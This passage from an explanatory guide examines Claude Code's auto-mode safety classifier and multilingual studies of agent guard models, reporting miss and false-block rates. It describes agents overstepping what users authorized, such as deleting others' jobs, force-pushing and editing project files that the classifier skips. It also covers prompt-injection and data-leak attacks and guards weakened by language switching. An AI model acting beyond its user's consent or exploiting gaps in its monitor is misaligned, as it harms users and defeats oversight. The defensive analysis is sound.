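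## Checks by a second model that reads the action

Simple code can compare "40 euros" in a request with 4,000 in a tool call. It takes more judgement to decide whether "settle up with the plumber" covers a payment of 40 euros and a 5 euro tip. Some developers give this job to a guard model, a second model that judges a proposed action before it runs.

The best-documented example is in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits a programmer's files and runs commands on her computer. In manual mode, it asks her before most of these actions. In auto mode, a guard model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews them instead. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default on several plans on 14 August. In October, the company announced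 the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps, so people who have never written code may come to rely on it too.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Many of the agent's actions never reach the classifier. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and applies any rules the user has written for particular commands.
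- **Tier 2:** It allows the agent to create and edit files inside the project folder.
- **Tier 3:** It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere.

Anthropic exempts project files because checking every edit would slow down ordinary programming. Programmers can also review edits later using version control software, which records each change to a project.

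When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Otherwise, a user who had once allowed all Python programs would exempt some of the most dangerous commands from the check. Symfony's example had a similar weakness, because one "always" covered every later payment. Claude Code keeps narrow permissions, such as one to run a particular test. It also keeps rules that forbid an action, which Anthropic recommends for anything that must never run, because they block the action before the classifier sees it.

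Anthropic's current documentation describes some exceptions. Edits to certain sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, don't get the usual exemption for project files. If a command would delete the user's home folder, Claude Code normally asks her directly in the terminal. If she doesn't respond within two minutes, it refuses the command.

### The probe and the two stages

A separate probe scans each web page, file or other tool result for planted instructions before the agent reads it. If the probe flags something, the agent receives the text with a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request. The warning makes an attack less likely to succeed, but the malicious text remains in the conversation.

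The classifier acts later, after the agent has written a tool call but before the call runs. Its first stage gives a one-word decision to block or allow the call, without written reasoning. Anthropic instructs this stage to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the call, the call runs; otherwise, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons step by step and may reverse the decision.

The second stage never receives the calls that the first stage allowed, so it can correct a false block but not a miss. It can also create new misses by releasing dangerous calls that the first stage blocked.

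Anthropic instructs the classifier to consider what an action would do, however harmless the command looks. For example, if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier has to judge the program. It compares the action with a list of things to block, such as mass deletion, and then with a list of exceptions. Finally, it considers what the user has authorized. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. The classifier treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not as an instruction to fix it.

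When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Consent becomes harder to trace when one agent gives part of a job to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would appear, so a task that the first agent invented looks like the user's own request. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user said. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning to the report.

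### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the tool results from its input. According to the current documentation, the classifier also receives the project's file of standing instructions but does not receive tool calls that only read or search.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. An agent might write that the user "implicitly approved" an action earlier, or that a file certainly belongs to the user. These statements could be wrong, and a classifier that received them might rely on them. Anthropic removes the tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. If a web page contains an instruction to send a password file to a stranger, the classifier receives only the agent's attempt to send the file, without the page.

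Anthropic also tested a version of the classifier that saw the agent's messages and the tool results, and it performed worse on a set of real actions that had gone too far. Anthropic's explanation is that the extra text is harder for the classifier to handle and gives the agent more chances to present its actions favourably. A version that saw only tool calls had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for. These comparisons support Anthropic's choice, although Anthropic gives no error rates for the versions it rejected.

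One disadvantage is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this disadvantage in return for better protection against planted instructions.

The documentation lists these inputs only for checks that Claude Code requests itself. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the main model's requests, and those reviews may use different inputs.

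### What happens to a bare "yes"

Suppose the assistant that can pay the plumber used the same kind of classifier. The user asks for a summary of her messages, the assistant asks her a question, and she says "yes". The table shows two versions of this conversation.

| | She approves the payment | She approves something else |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Summarise my messages" | "Summarise my messages" |
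| Assistant's question, which the classifier doesn't see | "Shall I pay the plumber 40 euros?" | "Shall I read the next message?" |
| User's reply | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Tool call | 40 euros to the plumber | 40 euros to the plumber |

Without the assistant's question, the two versions are identical, so the classifier will either wrongly block the payment in the first case or wrongly allow it in the second. More reasoning won't help, because the information that separates the cases is missing.

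Removing the assistant's question also keeps its wording from misleading the classifier about whether the user agreed to a payment, even if the assistant asks in Finnish or hides the request in friendly talk. A classifier that never accepted a bare "yes" would resist disguised confirmations, but it would also reject some real approvals.

Anthropic's current documentation describes a similarly strict rule. A user can clear many blocks by telling Claude that the action is allowed, but she has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a force push overwrites the shared history of a branch (a line of development in a project), which can destroy other people's work. To approve one, the user has to name the branch, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. Her approval normally covers only that action, and some blocks remain whatever she says.

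Under this rule, "yes" wouldn't approve the plumber's payment, but "yes, pay the plumber 40 euros" could. The longer answer contains the payee and the amount, so the classifier can compare it with the tool call without seeing the question. The user has to type a few more words, which seems reasonable for a payment but would be tiresome for every small action.

A user can also set a limit, such as "don't push", and the classifier blocks matching actions until she lifts it in a later message. The classifier has to find the limit in the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and removes the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

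Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool also lets the agent ask the user questions in a dialog. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it among the tools that no mode approves automatically. But Anthropic's list of what the classifier reads doesn't mention the user's answers. If Claude Code treats an answer like any other tool result, the classifier doesn't receive it. If Claude Code passes the answer on, the classifier also needs the question, and the agent could influence the classifier's decision through the question's wording. Developers can attach a note for the classifier to a tool result, which might be a more controlled way to provide the answer.

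For a time, the agent could continue without an answer to these dialogs. Anthropic has since made them wait by default, with an optional time limit. Thariq, the member of the Claude Code team who made the tool, wrote on Hacker News that questions had been unexpectedly holding up long jobs. He apologised and agreed that continuing without an answer should have been optional from the start. The absence of a reply is poor evidence of consent, even though it is a nuisance when a job stops overnight for a minor question.

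### Anthropic's results from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' work. The second contained 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

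| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls. In a session where the classifier handles 200 calls, that reduces the average from about 17 false blocks to just under one. A false block usually makes the agent try again rather than ending the session.

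The second stage also caused most of the misses. The first stage missed about 18 of the 1,000 data leaks, and the second allowed another 39 that the first had blocked. The second stage also caused about 60% of the misses for overreaching actions. Extra reasoning made the classifier more willing to allow an action, which was usually right for everyday calls but sometimes wrong for dangerous ones.

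In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger, such as a force push, a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly treated something the user had actually said as authorization for it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a set of changes a programmer submits for review. Cleaning it up could involve many steps, but the user hasn't mentioned a force push. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one. Anthropic writes that the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" and doesn't check whether the consent extends to everything the action would affect.

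Auto mode's classifier examined both the action and its context. It correctly identified what would run, but still accepted a loosely related piece of conversation as permission. So a developer can't fix the problem just by showing the tool call to a second model. That model also has to check whether the action's effects fall within the limits of the approval.

These failures didn't require a trick. The user's words were real, and she presumably understood them, but the classifier interpreted them more broadly than she intended. A confirmation in a language she can't read is a different problem, because she hasn't knowingly approved anything. Because the classifier accepts loose evidence, it could be vulnerable to both.

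The diagnosis is worth taking seriously because Anthropic had little to gain from publishing it, but Anthropic doesn't say how many misses it examined. A 17% miss rate on 52 actions means only about nine misses, and the first stage writes no reasoning for the ones it let through. If Anthropic looked only at this set, it had recorded reasoning for perhaps five or six misses.

Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The task is difficult because people rarely name every step of a job. Someone who says "clean up the PR" may be happy for the agent to rename files, correct comments and run tests, and a classifier that required separate approval for each would be almost as tiresome as manual mode. The classifier needs to be lenient with harmless steps and strict with dangerous ones within the same request.

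Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who had turned off all permission checks, but it could be worse for someone who carefully reviewed every action. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode when the agent is working on high-stakes infrastructure.

### A stress test with unclear instructions

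In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to "cancel my job". Claude searched a shared group of computers, chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this because the job might belong to somebody else.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks of this kind. They wrote 128 prompts covering four jobs: cancelling computing jobs, cleaning up stored files, restarting services and deleting old branches. They varied how clearly each prompt identified its target, how much the action could affect and whether it involved a development or live system. The tests included no attacker, and the user's aim was always clear, but the prompts left out details such as the exact target.

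For each prompt, the researchers listed in advance what the agent could change and what it had to leave alone. In one case it could cancel "job-dev-4812-a" but not "job-dev-4812-s". The researchers compared each of the agent's 253 changes with their list.

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorized changes, partly because 93 of the 253 changes were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. The test systems stored information about jobs and services in such files. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for a task, it often edited the file instead, with the same effect. This happened most when the agent was cleaning up stored files, where the miss rate reached 92.9%. Ji and colleagues also question Anthropic's reliance on version control for these edits, because in an automated session nobody may be reviewing them as they happen.

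Among the 160 changes the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. The exemption for project files therefore explains only about 11 percentage points of the difference from Anthropic's 17%, leaving another 53 points unexplained.

Most of that remaining difference probably comes from the choice of actions. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which somebody had noticed a problem, so many may have been easy to recognise as dangerous. Ji and colleagues chose tasks in which the command looks ordinary and only the target is wrong. Deleting a colleague's old branch looks almost the same as deleting your own, and the classifier can't see the tool results that might show who owns it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged at launch that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous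 or when it lacks information about the user's environment.

The classifier rarely flagged the agent for deleting a single, precisely named branch that belonged to somebody else, but it flagged commands that deleted several branches at once more often. Ji and colleagues suggest that it was responding to the size of the action instead of checking whether the user had authorized that target. They caution that the mix of tasks may account for part of this pattern.

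The classifier was also more cautious on live systems, where its false-block rate was 34.8%, compared with 9.2% on development systems. It still missed 74.7% of the unauthorized changes on live systems. Ji and colleagues propose having it ask the user to confirm a risky action instead of refusing it. That would let many legitimate changes go ahead, but it wouldn't stop the unauthorized ones that the classifier misses.

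The researchers warn against reading the 81.0% figure as an estimate of how often auto mode fails in everyday use. They tested the version available in April 2026 with one agent model, ran each prompt once and used artificial systems built for the test. Another language model judged the results, but this probably had little effect on the figure. The judging model disagreed with a human reviewer on only six of 50 sampled changes, and reversing those six judgments would lower the miss rate to 79.6%. The test is good evidence that auto mode can perform very badly when an action is harmful only because the user didn't authorize its target.

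### Later changes and outside tests

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the user's environment. For example, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and shows the classifier the result. It also checks whether a destination for code is public, private or trusted. These checks give the classifier some of the facts it lacked, without requiring it to read the agent's account or the full text of a web page.

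Anthropic made many of these changes after a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks, including attempts to leak data, into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

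Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on unseen attacks are stronger evidence, because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to fit them. If the miss rate on unseen attacks also began at 12%, these changes would bring it to just under 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic cautions that the 7% applies only to these artificial attacks, which were more malicious than anything it expects Claude to attempt unprompted.

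Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user agrees. To take such an action, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This avoids having to judge how far her approval extends, but it is practical only for actions that people seldom need.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one 10 times per model, for a total of 720 attempts on each model. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

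None of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review on, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded. Without these checks, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models with permission checks off, and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access.

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the test gives little evidence of how much auto mode itself contributes. Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds. Auto mode gave the safer overall result, but the figures don't show that its classifier is better than OpenAI's.

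The comparison has other limits. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model. It also used its own connection to the browser, so the test left out protections in the companies' own browser products. The test covered the software available in mid-July, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that in late August 2026 the security researcher Rehberger reported a working attack on Claude Code in auto mode, based on a small number of runs.

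Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, people may have chosen manual mode for riskier work. Auto mode also did better in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, which avoided that problem.

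### Similar checks in other agents

Google's check for Gemini also compares the proposed action with the user's request and the earlier steps. Like auto mode's classifier, it can detect a payment to the wrong person even if the conversation seems normal.

Anthropic's and Google's descriptions differ in which of the user's words the check considers. Auto mode's classifier receives all of her messages, including a later "yes", while Google mentions only her original request. If she asked for a summary and then said "yes" to a disguised question about a payment, a check based only on the original request would not treat her "yes" as permission. But she might also have decided to pay the plumber after hearing the summary. Such a check would block this payment too, unless the system accounted for her later decision in another way, such as Gemini's separate confirmation request.

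Including earlier steps could help the check detect when a series of harmless actions is leading to a result the user didn't want. But if the record of those steps contains text from a web page, an attacker could try to influence the check through the same page that misled the agent. Auto mode reduces this risk by removing tool results, but the check then loses some useful information.

Qwen Code, another coding agent, has a check much like Anthropic's. Its documentation, *Auto Mode*, describes a first stage that takes about 300 milliseconds and a reasoning stage that reviews only what the first has blocked. Rules that forbid an action take priority over both. The check uses a fast model if the user has chosen one, and otherwise the model that runs the session.

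Claude Code can also fall back on the session's own model if its usual classifier model isn't available. A second check by the same model may still catch errors, especially if it receives different information. But if the model misunderstands a phrase in the user's language, it could make the same mistake both when proposing the action and when checking it.

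## How checks perform across languages

Language switching can undermine a confirmation step in two ways. The guard model may handle a language less well than the agent does, and so misclassify the action. Or both models may handle the language well but the user may not understand it, so she approves an action without knowing what it is. A guard with better language skills helps only with the first problem.

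### When the guard can't read the language, and when the user can't

Suppose a Finnish speaker uses the same assistant as the woman with the plumber's bill and tells it in Finnish that it may pay the plumber but nobody else. The agent interprets this correctly, but the guard was trained mostly on English text and misses the words "nobody else". If a planted message later leads the agent to propose a payment to a stranger, the guard may allow it. A guard that processed Finnish better would be more likely to block the payment, because the text it receives includes the limit.

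The case of the English speaker who says "yes" to a payment request in Finnish is different, because a guard that is fluent in Finnish can understand the request but cannot tell whether she did. It receives the same clear question, matching tool call and affirmative reply either way.

Improving a guard's Finnish could make the user less safe. A guard that couldn't interpret the question might block the payment because it found no approval. After the improvement, it would find a request and a "yes", and let the payment through.

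A guard could compare the language of the assistant's request with the language the user has written in all morning. This sensible precaution needs only simple language-detection software, not a guard model. It helps by adding information about the user rather than by improving the guard's handling of Finnish. It would give the wrong result for people who read more languages than they write, and it needs the text of the assistant's request, which Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code doesn't receive. A more direct remedy is to show the request in a language the user has chosen.

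The studies below measure how guards and agents perform in different languages. One tests whether guards judge actions correctly, and the others mainly test whether models go along with harmful requests or planted instructions. None tests whether a user understood and approved an action, so they can't show how often people would say "yes" to a question they couldn't read.

### The same action with a translated request

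In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), who work at the security company Kontext, tested whether a guard's verdict depends on the language of the user's request. They used 1,220 steps from records of agents doing banking, travel and office tasks. Each step includes the user's request, the agent's actions so far and its proposed next tool call. The existing labels mark 868 steps as safe and 352 as unsafe.

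The researchers translated only the request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. A payment to a thief is just as unsafe when the user's request is in Turkish, so a reliable guard should give the same verdict. Guards sometimes change their verdicts for no clear reason, so the researchers also ran a version with only the spacing altered. They subtracted the verdict changes this caused from those seen after translation.

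They tested 19 guards. The table shows the average share of verdicts that changed, after this subtraction, for two groups of small models.

| Guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small general-purpose models | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Four models built to judge agents | 2.5% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 6.4% | 6.2% |

Guards changed more verdicts in languages with less digital text available for training. Models built specifically as guards changed the most, probably because their developers trained and tested them mainly in English. Translating the request had more effect than rewording it in English on every guard whose verdicts changed at all.

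Switching languages doesn't always make a guard's verdicts worse. ShieldAgent, a purpose-built guard, wrongly blocked 43.8% of safe steps in English and fewer in every other language. Other guards did get worse, and the kind of error tended to depend on their size. Some medium-sized models blocked more safe actions. For example, Nemotron 3.5, which has 30 billion parameters (learned values), wrongly blocked 33.8% in English and about 39% in Amharic. Only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed significantly more unsafe steps. The largest increase was in Nemotron Nano 9B, which missed 46.0% in English and about 53% in Amharic.

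These guards were already unreliable in English, so a developer would gain more by choosing a better guard than by correcting for language. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 1.2% of unsafe steps in English and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 2.3%. Neither rate changed significantly in the other languages tested, which for Claude were only German, French and Turkish.

Averages also hide some large changes. Translating one request for a hotel in Paris into Turkish raised the share of steps blocked by the guard TS-Guard from 12% to 92%. Translating "Please show me my unread emails" into Amharic raised the share blocked by Nemotron 3.5 from 36% to 93%. The email request covers only 14 steps, but it is close to the morning summary in the plumber example. An Amharic speaker with that guard might find that the assistant hardly worked.

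### What the strongest guard left out

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran Gemini 3.8 Flash without the user's request. It gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. It could identify the unsafe steps from the rest of the record, so the language of the request made no difference.

This is good protection against a translated request, but it is little evidence that a guard can check consent. A payment of 40 euros to the plumber is authorized only if the user asked for it. A guard that gives the same verdict with or without her request can't tell whether she did. Gemini might use the request when necessary, but the unsafe actions in this test were recognisable without it. Its near-perfect score therefore doesn't show that it could check an approval in Turkish or English.

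The test also mixed languages in an unusual way, with the user writing in Turkish, for example, while the agent's written reasoning remained in English. Some guards, including TS-Guard, changed more verdicts when that reasoning repeated the request in English. The researchers suggest that these guards reacted to an apparent conflict between the two versions. Others, including Nemotron 3.5, changed more verdicts when nothing repeated the request, which suggests that they treated the foreign language itself as suspicious.

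Both explanations are tentative, because the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. If the first is right, a guard might do better in an all-Turkish conversation than in a mixed one. A design like Anthropic's, which removes the agent's prose before the classifier sees the conversation, would also avoid some of the conflict.

The steps come from only 58 different requests, so the researchers say their margins of error are probably too narrow. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, and they relied on other models to check those translations. Amharic was the only language tested that doesn't use the Latin alphabet, so the test can't fully separate the effect of an unfamiliar script from that of a less common language.

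### Agents that accept more harmful requests

The agent's own judgement can also change with language. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help. The models could fetch the page or decline. Their English instructions told them to consider whether the request was appropriate and safe before using the tool.

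The researchers translated the requests into six languages. The table shows how often the models tried to fetch the page.

| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| Two medium-sized open models | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| Four closed models | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% |
| All ten | 46.9% | 55.9% | 73.2% |

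On average, models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% across all six languages. The increase depended heavily on the language. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, fetched the page for 21.3% of harmful requests in English, 23.6% in Chinese and 77.4% in Igbo.

The four closed models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo than in English. To check whether models were using the tool more often for all requests, Nawal and colleagues also gave eight of them harmless requests to summarise a page. The four closed models accepted about 95% of these in both languages, but their acceptance of harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. Poor translation doesn't explain much of this increase. When the researchers kept only the Igbo requests that had passed their strictest translation check, the average increase across all ten models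 fell from 27.5 to 23.3 percentage points.

Translating the agent's instructions and tool descriptions into the user's language raised the four closed models' acceptance of harmful requests by another 5.8 to 12.1 points. This suggests that rules, including those about when to ask for confirmation, may not work equally well in translation. However, the study didn't test confirmation rules, and several of its models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current.

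Translating only the web page didn't consistently make harmful answers more common. In the eight models that allowed a fair comparison, they became slightly less common. This suggests that outside text isn't dangerous merely because it is in a foreign language. But the pages contained harmful information that the user had asked for, not planted instructions, so the result doesn't show how agents handle injected instructions in a foreign language.

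### Inability that looks like safety

The small models in this study gave harmful answers less often in the four less common languages (52.7%) than in English (64.3%), even though they fetched more pages in those languages. A developer who looked only at the answers might conclude that these models were safer in Igbo than in English.

Nawal and colleagues checked whether the models had understood the requests. The small models identified the aim of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the less common languages. Their refusals stayed at about a quarter of all answers, while unusable answers rose from an estimated 8.2% to 22.0%, so much of the apparent safety came from not understanding the requests.

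A confused model's answer to a harmful question may do no damage, because the reader can't use it, but a payment the model makes in confusion still moves money. In this study, the small models understood less in the less common languages and used the tool more. Tests of a payment agent should therefore count tool calls as well as harmful answers.

An agent can also look unsafe because it can't do a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission tested two unnamed agents on fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, ignored a planted instruction, or handled a harmless but risky task by completing it safely or asking for clarification. It failed a harmless but risky task if it couldn't use its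 tools well enough to complete it.

Model A is a larger closed model, and Model B is a smaller open one. The table shows the percentage of tasks each passed in English and Chinese.

| Task | Model A, English | Model A, Chinese | Model B, English | Model B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, fraud | 56% | 38% | 44% | 28% |
| Harmful request, data leak | 34% | 17% | 10% | 21% |
| Planted instruction, fraud | 31% | 8% | 23% | 8% |
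| Planted instruction, data leak | 84% | 56% | 4% | 20% |
| Harmless but risky request, data leak | 72% | 68% | 12% | 48% |

Model A did worse in Chinese on every kind of task. Model B did better in Chinese on tasks that risked a data leak. On the harmless but risky requests, Model B's English score was low mainly because it failed to use its tools, so its higher score in Chinese doesn't show better judgement.

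The rows for planted instructions are closest to the plumber example because the user is innocent and somebody else is trying to misuse the agent. Both agents became more vulnerable to fraud in Chinese, but the exercise took only 13 fraud tasks from a benchmark for planted instructions. If the percentages are based on those 13 tasks, as they appear to be, Model A's fall from 31% to 8% means it passed one task instead of four. Seah and colleagues ran each test once and caution that their sample is too small to draw firm conclusions from the figures. They found no consistent pattern across all nine languages.

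### Errors in judging what an agent did

The exercise also used two language models as judges. They read the record of each completed task and decided whether the agent had acted safely. A guard makes a similar decision before an action runs, so the judges' errors are relevant to guards.

The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with those of people who knew the language. The more accurate judge's verdicts differed from theirs on 12% of fraud tasks in English and 34% in Chinese, and on 20% of data-leak tasks in English and 52% in Chinese. For the other judge, whose developer claimed support only for English, the rate rose from 16% in English to 45% in Chinese on fraud tasks, and from 34% to 65% on data-leak tasks.

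Some of these disagreements involved technical failures that people couldn't classify either. The main results leave out such cases, and in them the judges' disagreement rates were no more than 36% and 41% across all languages. This exclusion probably explains why the Chinese figures are higher. Even so, a developer who used either judge to measure an agent's safety in Chinese could easily mistake the judge's errors for the agent's.

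The judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification. The reviewers counted this as a failure because part of the task had already run, while some judges counted it as a pass. The same mistake would be serious in a confirmation step, where a question protects the user only if it comes before the action. But in Chinese, both judges were stricter than the reviewers, so a developer can't correct for the errors by making the judges stricter in every language.

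In these studies, only the Korean team observed whether agents ask before acting. The team noticed that agents more often asked a question or requested confirmation in English, and more often went straight ahead in Korean. It didn't count the confirmation requests, but thought the difference might help explain the lower pass rate in Korean. Among 239 matched pairs of results, 50 passed in English and failed in Korean, while only 9 passed in Korean and failed in English. If agents do ask less often in Korean, some users will lose the confirmation step before a guard or a misunderstood reply can affect the outcome.

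### A test that found little difference

Language had much less effect in *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), which tested three agents in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. A simulated user tried repeatedly to get each agent to carry out harmful tasks. The researchers estimated how likely each attempt was to succeed in each language compared with English.

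Attempts against GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in success in any language. Attempts against Gemini 3 Flash were more likely to succeed in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. Attempts against Qwen3-Next were less likely to succeed in Hindi and Telugu, but again this was mainly due to inability rather than safety, as the agent made mistakes with its tools and didn't produce what the attacker wanted.

On harmless tasks in Telugu, all three agents came within about three points of their English scores, so weaker ability doesn't explain the results as a whole. The agents were capable in every language, and language had no consistent effect on how easily a user could misuse them.

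These results conflict less with those of Nawal and colleagues than they seem to. The largest increases in that study were in Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole, which Talokar and colleagues didn't test. In Chinese and Hindi, which both studies include, the closed models' acceptance of harmful requests rose by only 4.6 points on average. The studies also measured different things. An agent that fetches a web page has taken one step towards a harmful result, while Talokar and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only after the agent completed a series of steps.

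Talokar and colleagues found larger differences between languages when they added separate filters to Qwen3-Next. The table shows how much each measure reduced harmful task completion, as a percentage of the level without it.

| Added protection | English | French | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 3.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 12.5% | 17.2% | 2.4% |
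| A safety instruction to the agent | 38.9% | 34.8% | 36.7% |

The safety instruction worked about equally well in all seven languages, but neither filter had much effect in Telugu. This would be expected if the agent interprets Telugu more accurately than the filters do. A developer who adds a filter to a multilingual agent should therefore test the filter in each language, even if the agent performs well in all of them.

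Language may matter more when the user is the victim. In both studies, the simulated user wanted the harmful result and understood the conversation. An agent can resist that user by recognising a harmful request. In the plumber example, paying a plumber is ordinary and harmless, and the agent has to recognise that the user didn't ask for it, so an agent that refuses every harmful request in Finnish could still make the payment.

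### Why performance changes

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the possible causes. They gave chat models 315 potentially harmful prompts in ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses. They then fitted a statistical model, of a kind that educational researchers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of an exam:

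*P*(safe) = *σ*(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

*P*(safe) is the probability of a safe response, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability. *θ* is the chat model's general ability to respond safely, and *δ* adjusts that ability for the language. *β* is the difficulty of the prompt in English, *γ* is the general difficulty of the language, and *τ* is any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language. *α* controls how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

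*τ* is useful because it measures differences that an average can hide. A model might respond safely to nearly everything in Swahili but fail on a few subjects. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, though it mattered more in extreme cases. One translation, for instance, had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car".

Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Native speakers examined 30 prompts that had an unusually large *τ* despite a perfect translation. In 12, they found an idea foreign to the culture or wording that had lost its threatening sense. The sample is so small that Zhang and colleagues consider this cause plausible but not established.

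English wasn't always the safest language. Of the 61 model configurations tested, 22 had their highest failure rate in English. This count overstates how common the pattern is, because the configurations include the same models at several randomness settings, and 16 of the 22 were versions of Grok. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent or guard will perform best in English.

Developers could translate everything into English before the guard checks it, an idea that Demirkiran and Ernstberger mention but didn't test. Translation could help a guard that handles Amharic poorly, but it might change what the user authorized. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger checked their own 58 Amharic translations, they had to correct four, including one in which "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner". A similar mistake in a payment instruction could make a guard block a payment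 that the user wanted or allow one that she had ruled out. Developers who use translation should keep names, amounts and account numbers unchanged and give the guard the original text as well.

### Harmless requests in an unfamiliar script

A guard can also block people because of the language or alphabet they use. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes how training can cause this. Developers often translate harmful prompts to teach a guard that they are still harmful in another language. If developers translate too few harmless prompts, the guard may learn to treat the language itself as a sign of danger.

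Suppose a guard's training data contains 1,000 examples in Amharic, of which 900 are harmful. The guard could label 90% of them correctly by blocking everything in the Amharic script, without learning what any of it means. It would then block an Amharic speaker who asked for her unread messages.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, presents a guard trained to avoid this error. Its training data covers 46 languages, with both harmful and harmless examples in each. The developers also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject, so the guard would have to learn the difference in intent.

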